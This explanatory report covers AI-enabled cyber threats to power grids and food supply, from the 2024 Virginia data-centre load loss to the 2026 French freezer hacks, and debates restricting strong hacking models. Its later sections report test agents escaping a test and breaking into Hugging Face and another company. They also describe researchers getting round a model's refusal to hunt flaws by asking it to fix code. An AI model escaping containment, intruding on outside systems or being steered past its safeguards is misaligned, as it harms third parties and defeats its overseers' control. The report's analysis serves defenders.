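On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a transmission line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. The failure caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. The grid kept running, but the data centres' protective systems counted the dips, and many were set to switch to batteries and generators after three within a minute. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, more than the output of a large nuclear reactor. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, investigated the incident.

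Nobody lost power. The frequency rose slightly, and the voltage climbed too high, so operators turned off equipment that normally supports it. The data centres then had to be reconnected by hand, which took hours.

The event exposed a gap in the N-1 rule. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of the largest power station, but about 60 separate data centres had behaved like a single component because their protection systems had similar settings. The Texas grid operator has since calculated that suddenly losing more than about 2,600 megawatts of demand could push its grid's frequency to a dangerous level. A few of the largest planned AI sites would together draw more than that.

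Grid operators want data centres to stay connected through short voltage dips and to reconnect gradually after longer ones. Data centre owners set their protection equipment to disconnect early because abnormal voltage can damage servers and interrupt customers' work. They would therefore bear the risk of any change, while everyone on the grid would share the benefit.

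## Could AI be used to disrupt food supplies?

A long blackout would spoil much of a country's fresh food, but hackers can also attack food companies while the power stays on. In October 2026, hackers heated the fridges and freezers of hundreds of French supermarkets overnight. No public evidence shows that AI was decisive in this or any other large attack on food companies so far.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization judges *food security* by four conditions. Enough food must exist (availability), people must be able to reach and afford it (access), it must be safe and nourishing (use), and these conditions must hold over time (stability). An attack may affect only one of the four. Ransomware at a wholesaler cuts off access to food that exists, a failed freezer makes food unsafe, and a livestock epidemic reduces the amount available.

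### Milk from farm to shop

Milk depends on others more than most foods, because it spoils quickly and cows need milking every day even if the dairy has closed.

| Stage | Software | Electricity and fuel | Where one firm matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | Milking robots and herd records | Power for milking and the cooling tank | The maker of the robots |
| Collection | Route planning | Diesel for the tankers | The dairy that buys the milk |
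| Dairy | Controls for heating and bottling | Power and gas for pasteurising | A plant that serves a whole region |
| Warehouse | Ordering and stock systems | Power for cooling, diesel for lorries | The distributor |
| Shop | Fridge controllers, tills and card payments | Power for cooling | The maker of the controllers |

There are many farms but few processors. Four companies slaughter about 85% of fattened cattle in the United States. Equipment makers can be just as dominant. Jacobs reports in *Copeland refrigeration controllers hit by critical flaws threatening supermarkets and cold storage* that Copeland, which makes refrigeration controls, says about two-thirds of North American grocery stores use its products.

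### Ransomware at processors and distributors

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's computers or steal its data and demand payment. They can stop a plant without touching the production line, because a plant that can't take orders or schedule lorries soon shuts down. The security company Dragos makes this point in Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs don’t need control system access to disrupt industrial production* (2026). In this respect, food companies are easier to stop than a power grid, where hackers normally have to reach the systems that control physical equipment.

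| Attack | Capacity affected | Disruption | Reported cost | Did shoppers go short? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBS, 2021 | About a fifth of US beef processing | A few days | $11 million ransom | Briefly, if at all |
| United Natural Foods, 2025 | A major US grocery distributor | About three weeks | $350–400 million in lost sales | Some shelves were empty |
| Co-op, Britain, 2025 | One national grocery chain | Weeks | Over £200 million in lost sales | Some stores lacked fresh food |
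| Mackay Sugar, Australia, 2026 | Two of the company's three mills | Two days until a partial restart | Not published | No reported shortage |
| French supermarkets, 2026 | Up to 7% of the country's supermarkets | One night, then up to a week to restock | Possibly tens of millions of euros | Some stores lacked fresh food |

JBS, the world's largest meat company, closed its American beef plants on 1 June 2021 after a cyberattack. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the country slaughtered 22% fewer cattle that day than a week earlier. According to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, the attack caused a meat shortage in the United States and other countries. But JBS said it lost less than one day's production. JBS has a fifth of the market, so the loss was less than 0.1% of the country's yearly supply,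 and any shortage in shops must have been small.

United Natural Foods, Whole Foods' main supplier, took much longer to recover. It shut down its network after finding intruders on 5 June 2025. Stores that relied on it could not easily switch, because rival distributors had neither the contracts nor the spare lorries. Even so, the lost sales were only a little over 1% of its annual revenue. The attack on the Co-op had a similar effect in Britain, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*.

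A cyberattack on a food company can hurt farmers even when shoppers notice nothing. IDM's *Food Sector Cyber Risk Exposed By Mackay Sugar Hit* reports that in June 2026 Mackay Sugar told about 1,300 farms to stop harvesting because cut cane quickly loses its sugar. Dragos found no evidence that the attackers had reached the mills' control systems.

The Food and Ag-ISAC, the food industry's body for sharing information on attacks, counted 167 ransomware incidents in 2023, 295 in 2025 and 227 in the first seven months of 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Urges USDA and FDA to Step Up Food Sector Cyber Preparedness* (2026). At that rate, the 2026 total would be about 390. An earlier count for 2025 was 265, or about 4% of the ransomware attacks that the body recorded across all sectors. Part of the rise may come from better counting, since the body attributes the growth across all sectors both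 to improved tracking and to a real increase, according to Johnson's *Food and ag sector weathers more ransomware attacks* (2026).

The Food and Ag-ISAC appears to have published no figure for how many of these incidents involved AI, though it helped to produce a guide that warns small food businesses about "AI-enabled threats", according to HSToday's *New Cybersecurity Guide Targets Rising Threats to Food and Agriculture SMBs*. AI would most plausibly help attackers gain access to a company's systems. Dragos found that the most consistently reported method in spring 2026 was deception, often by criminals who posed as a company's IT staff on Microsoft Teams. A language model can write such messages fluently in many languages. AI may therefore have already increased the number of attacks on food companies, but this is an inference, and better tracking or more criminals could also explain the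 rise in reported attacks.

### The freezer attacks in Europe

On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers broke into the internet-connected controllers that run supermarket fridges in France. They raised the temperatures and switched off alarms, so many employees discovered the damage only when they arrived in the morning. One manager in Normandy found his freezers at 40°C. French officials later counted 700 affected commercial sites and at least 15 fires, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. The sites included supermarkets, butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories.

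Hindustan Times' *Cyberattack targets refrigerators at French supermarkets* reports that the finance minister, Roland Lescure, told parliament the country's food supplies were not at risk. France has about 10,000 supermarkets, so at least 93% of them were unaffected. The cost is uncertain. The Normandy manager threw away €3,000 of food, and if every affected site had lost that much, the total would have been about €2 million. One supermarket owner estimated tens of millions of euros, which would require much heavier losses at larger stores or a lot of damaged equipment.

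On 9 November France blamed the first wave of freezer hacks on Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iran denies involvement, according to The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026). A second wave in early November hit fridges at French blood banks and more than 100 establishments in at least ten other countries. By late November no government had publicly blamed anyone for the second wave.

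Arab48's *التحقيقات تكشف تفاصيل حادثة اختراق 700 متجر في فرنسا* (2026) reported that, a week after the first attack, there was no evidence the hackers had used AI. Ken Munro of the British security company Pen Test Partners called the attack relatively simple and thought skilled teenagers could have done it.

Two later experiments help show how much AI could add. The security company Claroty gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model, information about known flaws in a controller from Danfoss, which made many of the French units. With the model's help, Claroty's researchers took full control of a laboratory unit in 28 minutes for about $6, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *28 minutes et 6 dollars* (2026). They had to correct the model when it followed a wrong lead. People at the Dutch company Midnight Blue found six new flaws in the same controller model in an hour without AI, according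 to Mynavi News' *冷蔵・冷凍設備の制御装置に6件の脆弱性、認証なしで乗っ取りの恐れ* (2026).

The tasks were different, so the times don't measure uplift exactly. But if specialists can find new flaws in an hour, AI saves them little time. It would help people without those skills more, but Claroty's test doesn't show how much because experts guided the model.

The response also suggests that hackers could not easily repeat the attack on the same scale. The number of control panels of the kind involved that were visible on the internet in France fell by 71%, from 1,825 before the attack to 537 three days afterwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *France*. Owners had mostly disconnected the equipment instead of updating it. British shops largely escaped both waves because few use Danfoss equipment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw*. To reach them too, an attacker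 would have needed to break into other makers' products.

### Farm machinery and satellite positioning

Modern tractors can steer themselves by satellite to within a few centimetres, and some manufacturers can update or lock their machines over the internet. GAO warns that attackers could override automated systems so that crops get too little or too much water, or the wrong amount of fertiliser.

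A remote lock has already disabled stolen farm machines. In 2022 Russian soldiers stole about $5 million worth of equipment from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and took some of it to Chechnya, where they couldn't start it. A hacker with the same access might lock machines on working farms, but there is no public record of such an attack across a region.

The best evidence of what a widespread failure would cost is a solar storm that disrupted satellite positioning in May 2024, while farmers in the American Midwest were planting. Some had to stop. Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, later estimated the cost at about $17,000 for an average farm there. Consumers did not face shortages. Drivers can steer by hand, though more slowly, and a poor planting season reduces supply only months later, when buyers have had time to look for other sources.

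One attack is known to have harmed an animal. In a case made public in 2024, ransomware cut a Swiss farmer off from his milking robot's data. The robot kept working, but without the data he did not learn in time that a calf had died inside its mother, and he lost the cow as well.

There is also little evidence that AI helps attackers disrupt food supplies. BlueDot Impact reports that Chinese hackers used Claude in a nine-month campaign in Vietnam that reached agricultural management systems, but it describes no effect on harvests. An attacker who wants to jam satellite signals also needs a radio transmitter near the field, which better software can't replace.

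### Loss of power or fuel

A power cut can stop every stage of the milk supply chain at once. The USDA advises that, without power, a closed fridge keeps food safe for about four hours and a full freezer for about 48. During the Texas winter storm of 2021, dairies without power could not accept milk from farms. The state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, said farmers were pouring away $8 million worth of milk a day while shops ran out.

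Fuel shortages disrupt food supplies more slowly. During the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, filling stations across the south-eastern United States ran dry, but food deliveries largely continued. A shutdown of several weeks would be more serious, because lorries carry most food between farms, plants and shops.

AI adds to this danger only as far as it makes attacks on grids or pipelines easier, and a long national blackout remains very hard to cause. Many large dairies and cold stores have generators, and suppliers outside the affected area can send tinned and dried food that needs no cooling. These measures work for days in a regional blackout but would work much less well in a national one, because generators need fuel deliveries and nobody nearby would have supplies to spare.

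### Crop and animal disease

A serious livestock disease reduces supply because it kills animals, officials cull whole herds to stop it, and other countries ban the meat. The 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak in Britain, which was not deliberate, led to the slaughter of more than six million animals and cost about £8 billion. British shoppers could still buy meat, partly because imports continued.

Proven cases of sabotage are rare. The most damaging suspected case began in 1989, when a fungal disease appeared on cocoa farms in the Brazilian state of Bahia. Production fell by about three-quarters over the following decade. Years later, a man claimed that he and others had spread the disease for political reasons, but nobody has proved it. Shops still had chocolate because West African farmers were growing more cocoa, but farm workers in Bahia lost their jobs and had nothing to replace them.

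Official assessments of AI and biology concentrate on human epidemics. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies concluded that AI tools could not yet design a new virus from scratch and that people would still have to make and test any design a model produced. Later that year, researchers in California reported that they had used AI to write the genomes of working viruses that infect bacteria, so the first conclusion may not hold for long, though people still have to make and test the designs.

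No official or peer-reviewed study appears to have measured how much AI would help someone attack crops or livestock, so the concern is based on extrapolation from human disease. This is partly reasonable because much of the same biological knowledge applies. But the costliest farm outbreaks have come from diseases that already exist in nature, so a model's skill at designing new diseases may matter less than it would for a human pandemic.

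AI developers' safety thresholds mostly concern harm to people, and none of the main ones seems to mention crops or livestock separately. Anthropic and Google DeepMind base theirs on weapons that could cause mass casualties or similar catastrophes. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A farm epidemic could in principle meet the economic test, but the 2001 British foot-and-mouth outbreak would have fallen far short of it. A model that helped someone cause a disaster of that size might therefore not count as dangerous under OpenAI's definition.

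### Why most shortages have been short

The Record noted that none of the 167 ransomware attacks of 2023 caused widespread chaos. A country usually has many producers of each food, and shoppers who can't find beef can buy chicken. Stocks also help. The world stores roughly 30% of the grain it consumes in a year, although China holds much of this and might not share it.

Food supplies often recover quickly, even after large losses. Bird flu killed or led to the culling of tens of millions of American laying hens, and the average price of a dozen eggs reached $6.23 in March 2025, about double the price a year earlier, but fell below $4 by summer.

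These defences are weakest where a few firms make something that people can't replace. In February 2022 the American company Abbott closed a factory in Michigan because of possible contamination. The factory made about a fifth of the country's infant formula, close to JBS's share of beef, but parents struggled to find formula for months, and the government flew in supplies from Europe. Babies can't switch to another food, safety rules slowed the restart, and trade barriers had kept most foreign brands out.

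An attacker who searched the food system for such products could do more harm than the hackers who closed JBS's plants. AI could help find these products, but analysts can also identify them from public market data, so AI might add little. Governments could identify the products first and stockpile them.

Nakasone told Axios that an accidental attack by runaway AI agents would probably hit something less well protected, such as water or food, though this is an expert's guess.

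### If industry stopped for a year

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), by Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues, examines a much worse case than any recorded attack. It estimates how harvests would change if the whole world lost its electrical infrastructure for more than a year, assuming that farmers rationed existing stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides in the first year and had none after that. Yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 15 to 37% in the first year, depending on the crop, and by 35 to 48% once the stocks ran out. Losses would reach about 75% in parts of Europe and the Americas. Most African countries would lose less because their farmers use less of these supplies.

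Enough food could still exist after such losses. Of every 100 calories that the world's crops provide, people eat about 55 directly and animals eat about 36, according to a 2013 study by Emily Cassidy and colleagues. Only about 12% of the calories that animals eat reach people as meat, milk and eggs, which adds about 4 and brings the total people get to about 59.

If all crops lost 35 to 48% of their yield, 52 to 65 of every 100 calories now grown would remain. If people ate all of these directly, they would get 88 to 110% of the calories they get now. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a non-profit that studies such scenarios, argues on similar grounds that governments could feed everyone by redirecting animal feed to people and bringing more land into use.

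The calculation leaves out how to get the food to people, which is the hardest part. Pumps, cold stores and payment systems would fail without electricity, and cities hold only a few days' food. Governments would also have to persuade farmers to give up animal feed and persuade countries with surplus food to export it. The scenario is far more severe than a cyberattack on one country. After a week-long blackout in the United States, most of the world's farms and ports would still be working, so other countries could send help.

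### Government action

The USDA announced the *National Farm Security Action Plan* on 8 July 2025. It covers foreign ownership of farmland, supply chains, fraud in food aid, research security, USDA spending, plant and animal health, and critical infrastructure. A month earlier, prosecutors had charged two Chinese researchers with smuggling a crop fungus into the United States and described the fungus as a potential agroterrorism weapon. Plant scientists pointed out that it was already common there.

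Foreign ownership of farmland has received much of the attention. Chinese investors held about 277,000 acres at the end of 2023, roughly 0.03% of privately owned American farmland, which is too little to cause a food shortage if left fallow. The stronger concern is spying from land near military bases. The Government Accountability Office has recommended that the USDA share more detailed data on foreign purchases with the committee that reviews foreign investment.

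Freezers failed at shops on at least six American military bases in August 2026, and the Pentagon was treating the failures as suspected hacking, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*. On 5 November, five federal agencies told operators to disconnect refrigeration systems from the internet, change passwords and install updates, CBS News' *Federal agencies warn organizations about potential cyberattacks on industrial refrigerators* reports. The agencies also advised operators to set safe temperature limits with alerts, which would help with faulty fridges as well as hacked ones.

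GAO's study, published two weeks later, found weaknesses at the two agencies responsible for the sector, the USDA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Neither gave the government's cybersecurity agency real-time information on threats, and neither had run a cyber exercise for the food sector. The FDA also lacked coordinated plans for responding to a cyber emergency. USDA officials told the auditors that their homeland-security office had nobody working full time on protecting the sector and no money set aside for it. The FDA's parent department accepted GAO's recommendations, but the USDA rejected the two addressed to it and asked GAO to remove or redirect them.

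On the day GAO published the study, the USDA told employees that hackers had broken into one of its systems. IBTimes UK's *US Agriculture Department Hack Raises Fears Over Food Safety Data* reports that the department took several applications offline, which delayed loans and payments to farmers. An official said no data had been lost, and there is no confirmed evidence that the hackers reached food-safety or animal-disease records.

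## Are power and food suppliers safer when the strongest models are restricted?

An AI model that can find a flaw in a dairy's ordering system or a utility's control software helps both the owner, who can repair the flaw, and an attacker, who can exploit it. Restricting the model keeps it from both. Suppliers are safer if the restriction slows attackers more than it slows repairs, and small suppliers are often slow to make repairs anyway.

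### The race to repair a flaw

To use a software flaw, an attacker needs an *exploit*, a program or method for breaking in through it. The software's maker closes the flaw with a *patch*, which each customer then has to install. By convention, researchers who find a flaw tell the maker privately and publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes out before then, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

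A published patch also helps attackers, because it reveals the flaw it fixes. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take specialists a while. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, report that one of them exploited several serious published flaws within hours, with help from a model now more than two years old. Models can also speed up patch writing, but software makers were seldom the main cause of delay. Google's flaw-hunting team says makers fixed about 97% of the flaws it reported before its deadline. Many attacks succeed long after a patch is released, because customers have not installed it.

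Old control equipment is especially slow to patch. A utility may keep a relay or pump controller for decades and can't restart it for every patch. Engineers have to test the patch, schedule a shutdown, and make sure the grid could survive another failure during it. They may also have to wait for the manufacturer. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a free encryption library used in thousands of products. Website owners could fix it quickly, but owners of affected industrial control systems waited weeks for manufacturers to rebuild and test their software. Owners never received a patch if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

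### A large utility and a small one

Suppose a manufacturer publishes a patch, and attackers need 30 days to build an exploit from it, or two days with a stronger model. A utility is exposed from the day the exploit exists until the day it installs the patch. The installation times here are assumptions.

| System | Days to install the patch | Days exposed if the exploit takes 30 days | Days exposed if it takes 2 days |
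|---|---|---|---|
| Large utility, office network | 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Large utility, control equipment | 60 | 30 | 58 |
| Small utility, office network | 60 | 30 | 58 |
| Small utility, control equipment | 365 | 335 | 363 |

If a restriction means attackers still need 30 days, it spares each system at most 28 days of exposure. That fully protects the large utility's office network but makes little difference to the small utility's control equipment, which is still exposed for 11 months. If the small utility cut its installation time to 90 days, that equipment would be exposed for only 88 days, even to attackers with the stronger model.

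A model could save some of that time by listing which devices contain the flaw and helping to test the patch. It could not make the manufacturer work faster or let the utility switch off a line during a heatwave. The utility would also need someone with time to use the model.

### Defenders with few resources

The example leaves out the number of attackers, which is Murphy and Stone's main concern. They study "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. Such organisations are common. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% required proof of identity besides a password.

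Most of these organisations have escaped serious attacks, in the authors' view, because skilled attackers are scarce, their time is expensive and some fear arrest. AI weakens all these protections. It can carry out more of an attack without supervision, it helps less skilled people, and it hides the personal habits that investigators use to identify a hacker.

Suppose attackers try to break into the small utility's control equipment once every ten years on average. If the equipment is exposed for 335 days before the utility installs the patch, it can expect about 0.09 attempts in that time. If cheap AI raises the rate to once a year, and a faster exploit lengthens the exposure to 363 days, it can expect about one. Nearly all of that elevenfold increase comes from more frequent attempts. This is a strong reason to keep powerful models from the general public, provided that attackers can't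 get equally useful ones elsewhere.

Many American electricity suppliers fit the description. Rural electric cooperatives, which belong to their customers, supply 42 million people. T&D World's *7 AI Threats Utilities and Co-ops Are Not Ready For* contrasts them with large investor-owned utilities, which have dedicated security teams. When hackers struck the Delta-Montrose Electric Association in Colorado in 2021, the power stayed on, but staff worked many weeks of overtime to build workarounds and repair the damage, according to Colorado Country Life.

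Better tools may not help an organisation that ignores its own warnings. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old application. Hackers got in two months later and took the records of about 148 million Americans. Murphy and Stone think an AI tool that kept a list of the company's systems might have found the forgotten application. But Equifax's auditors had recommended such a list years earlier, and managers had not acted on the recommendation.

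Murphy and Stone published in August 2025, before Anthropic's Mythos models existed, and they predict a surge in attacks but do not measure one. They propose remedies including public subsidies for security audits and a right for customers to sue careless companies. Both would help whether or not a government restricts any model.

### Who got the strongest models

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, which build or maintain some of the world's most widely used software. Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners had used the first Mythos model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

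Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Its figures for 22 May show how much harder it is to fix flaws than to find them.

| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
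| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. For flaws of all severities, the share was about 6%, or 97 of 1,596, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Anthropic points out that many reports were recent and that some patches go unannounced. It also concedes that its reports were adding work to an already overloaded system, and that some maintainers, who are often volunteers, had asked it to slow down.

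Companies that repair their own code have been faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. A supplier may therefore gain more from a good public model and the staff to use it than from a restricted model that finds more flaws.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power and water companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. No small utility serves that many people, but one could still benefit if the programme admitted the maker of its equipment, whose patches would go to every customer. Outsiders can't check how often this happens because, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*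 noted, Anthropic named neither the new partners nor their countries.

After the June export order cut off access to Mythos 5, only American organisations got it back at first, so a foreign power company in the programme had to wait longer.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is larger and has done more to reach small suppliers. It began on 12 May and grew out of an earlier scheme for vetted users (Turner, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*). Its basic tier supports routine defence with OpenAI's standard models, while a higher tier gives approved organisations specialised cyber models. By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, including police and defence bodies. It then promised $1 billion in help for defenders with small budgets, mainly in water, electricity, banking and local government, and wants them to use the subsidised access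 within six months (OpenAI, 2026, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*).

Paganini notes in *OpenAI Announced $1B in Defensive Tools for Water Utilities* (2026) that the $1 billion consists of product credits and subsidised access. A cooperative can't use credits to hire an engineer or replace a 20-year-old controller. Axios reports in *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) that OpenAI does offer some training, including a pilot with a body that shares threat information among state and local governments.

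| | Project Glasswing | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations admitted | About 200 by June 2026 | 2,000 by September 2026 |
| Small utilities | None named; they may benefit through equipment makers | A priority for subsidised access |
| Farm cooperatives and food companies | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Foreign operators | Members in more than 15 countries, with access to Mythos 5 cut off in June | Subsidised access to reach partner countries later |

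The US government counts food and agriculture among its 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so a large dairy could presumably apply to Daybreak as an infrastructure operator. But the USDA has no full-time staff for protecting the sector, so farm cooperatives have no obvious official to argue on their behalf.

In his order of 2 June, Trump told agencies to help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks get AI security tools. The order also set up a channel for infrastructure operators, AI companies and the government to coordinate patches, S&P Global reported. The trade association for local public utilities runs a separate programme, with federal money, that assesses office networks and control equipment.

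### The case for restriction

Anthropic argued for restriction in May, before the government acted. It wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a Mythos-class model, and that releasing one without them would make it much cheaper for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. In June it expected many other developers to have such models within 6 to 12 months. By that reasoning, a restriction gives some months for repairs and helps little unless someone makes them.

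Small suppliers have the most to lose from an early release. Chris Meserole, who heads an association of large AI developers, told a House subcommittee that poorly defended water and energy operators had often not been worth a skilled attacker's effort, but that automation would probably change this. His testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), also suggests that any delay would be short, because the newest models' hacking ability followed a trend of nearly two years and other models were likely to catch up. Distillation can speed this up, and the resulting models lack the original's safeguards.

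### The specialists' letter

Two days after the June export order, security specialists published an open letter asking the government to lift it. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter, and nearly 150 people had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that other American models and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi could do similar work, so the order took a good tool from defenders and left attackers with plenty of others. According to SC Media, they said defenders lose more because defenders are "bound by policy" and attackers are not.

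In the research behind the order, Fable 5 refused to look for security flaws in the test code but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then turned its output by hand into tests of the patches. Katie Moussouris, a signatory whom Anthropic had asked to review the research, argued that the requests worked because they were defensive, and that a model trained to refuse them would be worse at repairing software, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

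The letter's two main claims are in tension. If other models were nearly as good, attackers gained little from Mythos, but defenders also lost little when it disappeared. The signatories can answer that a company can't simply replace an approved model with a Chinese one, whereas a criminal can. This is a fair point about Chinese models, but American companies could still buy OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or an older Claude.

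The claim that the models were not unique also fits Fable 5 better than Mythos 5. Stamos himself said only the Mythos models could turn the kind of result in the research into a fully automated attack, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The July tests of Kimi K3 gave evidence of a similar gap between closed and open models.

Many signatories also had a commercial interest because they work for companies that sell security products or use these models, but they could still be right about the order's effects. Their proposals were moderate. Defense One (2026) reported that they asked the government to consult industry and academics, make rules through a democratic process, and give companies time to fix a problem before punishing them.

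A selective programme addresses much of the letter's argument, because it gives defenders the model and keeps it from most attackers. But it works only if it admits the organisations that need the model. The June order did not do this, since it excluded even Canadian grid operators.

### Should a state disclose a flaw or keep it?

Governments have an interest in both defense and attack. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a common industrial controller can tell the manufacturer, which protects utilities at home, or keep the flaw secret and use it to enter foreign networks. The NSA, for example, both protects American military networks and spies on foreign ones.

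The United States decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies. A board from ten departments and agencies weighs how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and how useful it is for spying. The board can vote if its members disagree, and each year it reviews the flaws that were kept secret. The Energy Department has a seat on the board but the USDA does not, although an agency can ask to join a case that affects it.

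The rules favour disclosure in most cases, but outsiders can't tell how the board applies them. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023 but did not publish how many it kept. Some flaws never reach the board, for instance because a foreign partner supplied them on condition of secrecy.

Attackers can get hold of a software flaw that an agency has kept secret. The NSA knew about a Windows flaw for years and had an exploit for it, called EternalBlue. After hackers obtained the exploit, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to lock hundreds of thousands of computers, causing more than $4 billion in losses. Murphy and Stone put most of the blame on organisations that had not installed the patch, but Microsoft could have released it years earlier if the NSA had reported the flaw.

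AI makes it riskier to keep a software flaw secret because others may soon find it too. A 2017 RAND study estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws each year. At that rate, a flaw has about a 75% chance of staying secret for five years. If widely available models raised the rate to a hypothetical 30%, the chance would fall to 17%. An agency that expects rivals to find a flaw soon has less reason to keep it secret.

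Officials appear to have published nothing about how the board handles flaws that AI finds. The NSA has used Mythos to search for flaws, and the voluntary scheme of 2 June can give the government new models before other trusted partners get them, so the agency could find flaws in grid equipment before its maker has the same tool. The board discusses cases one by one and may also struggle with thousands of them. According to the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), members of Congress asked the national cyber director for a plan in May because AI was finding more flaws than existing processes could handle. They wrote about disclosure in general and did not ask how many flaws the government keeps.

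Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies that discover a flaw in their own products to report it to the industry ministry within two days, which gives the government an early look at the flaw.

### When test agents reach outside systems

A restriction on release does not apply to the developer's own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the company Hugging Face. Meta announced in August that its AI had also hacked another company, and agents that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications to the State Department. None of these incidents is known to have disrupted power or food supplies.

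Woodward and Rogoyski object to reports that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". They say the models pursued the goal they had been given, while OpenAI's staff had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. They conclude that much of the near-term danger comes from how developers contain and use their models, and that regulators pay too much attention to how models are released to the public. This criticism applies to the June order, which controlled who could use two models but set no requirements for Anthropic's internal tests.

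Holding back a dangerous model could even increase this risk if the developer uses the extra time to run more tests with the safeguards off. But releasing it untested would be worse, so the practical answer is better isolation and monitoring. The signatories of the White House accord still have to announce their plans for this.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) reported that in late August OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies called on organisations to make defence against AI-enabled hacking an immediate priority. The signatories warned in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* that defenders had only a "limited window". OpenAI and Anthropic sell the tools they were recommending, and their own agents had caused some of the summer's incidents.

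Suppliers can protect themselves in ways that don't depend on any model. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps told CyberScoop that defenders should look at what an intruder could reach once inside. A criminal or a stray test agent in a utility's office network can do far less harm if that network has no path to the breakers. Many French shop owners took a similar precaution after the freezer attacks by disconnecting their control panels from the internet.
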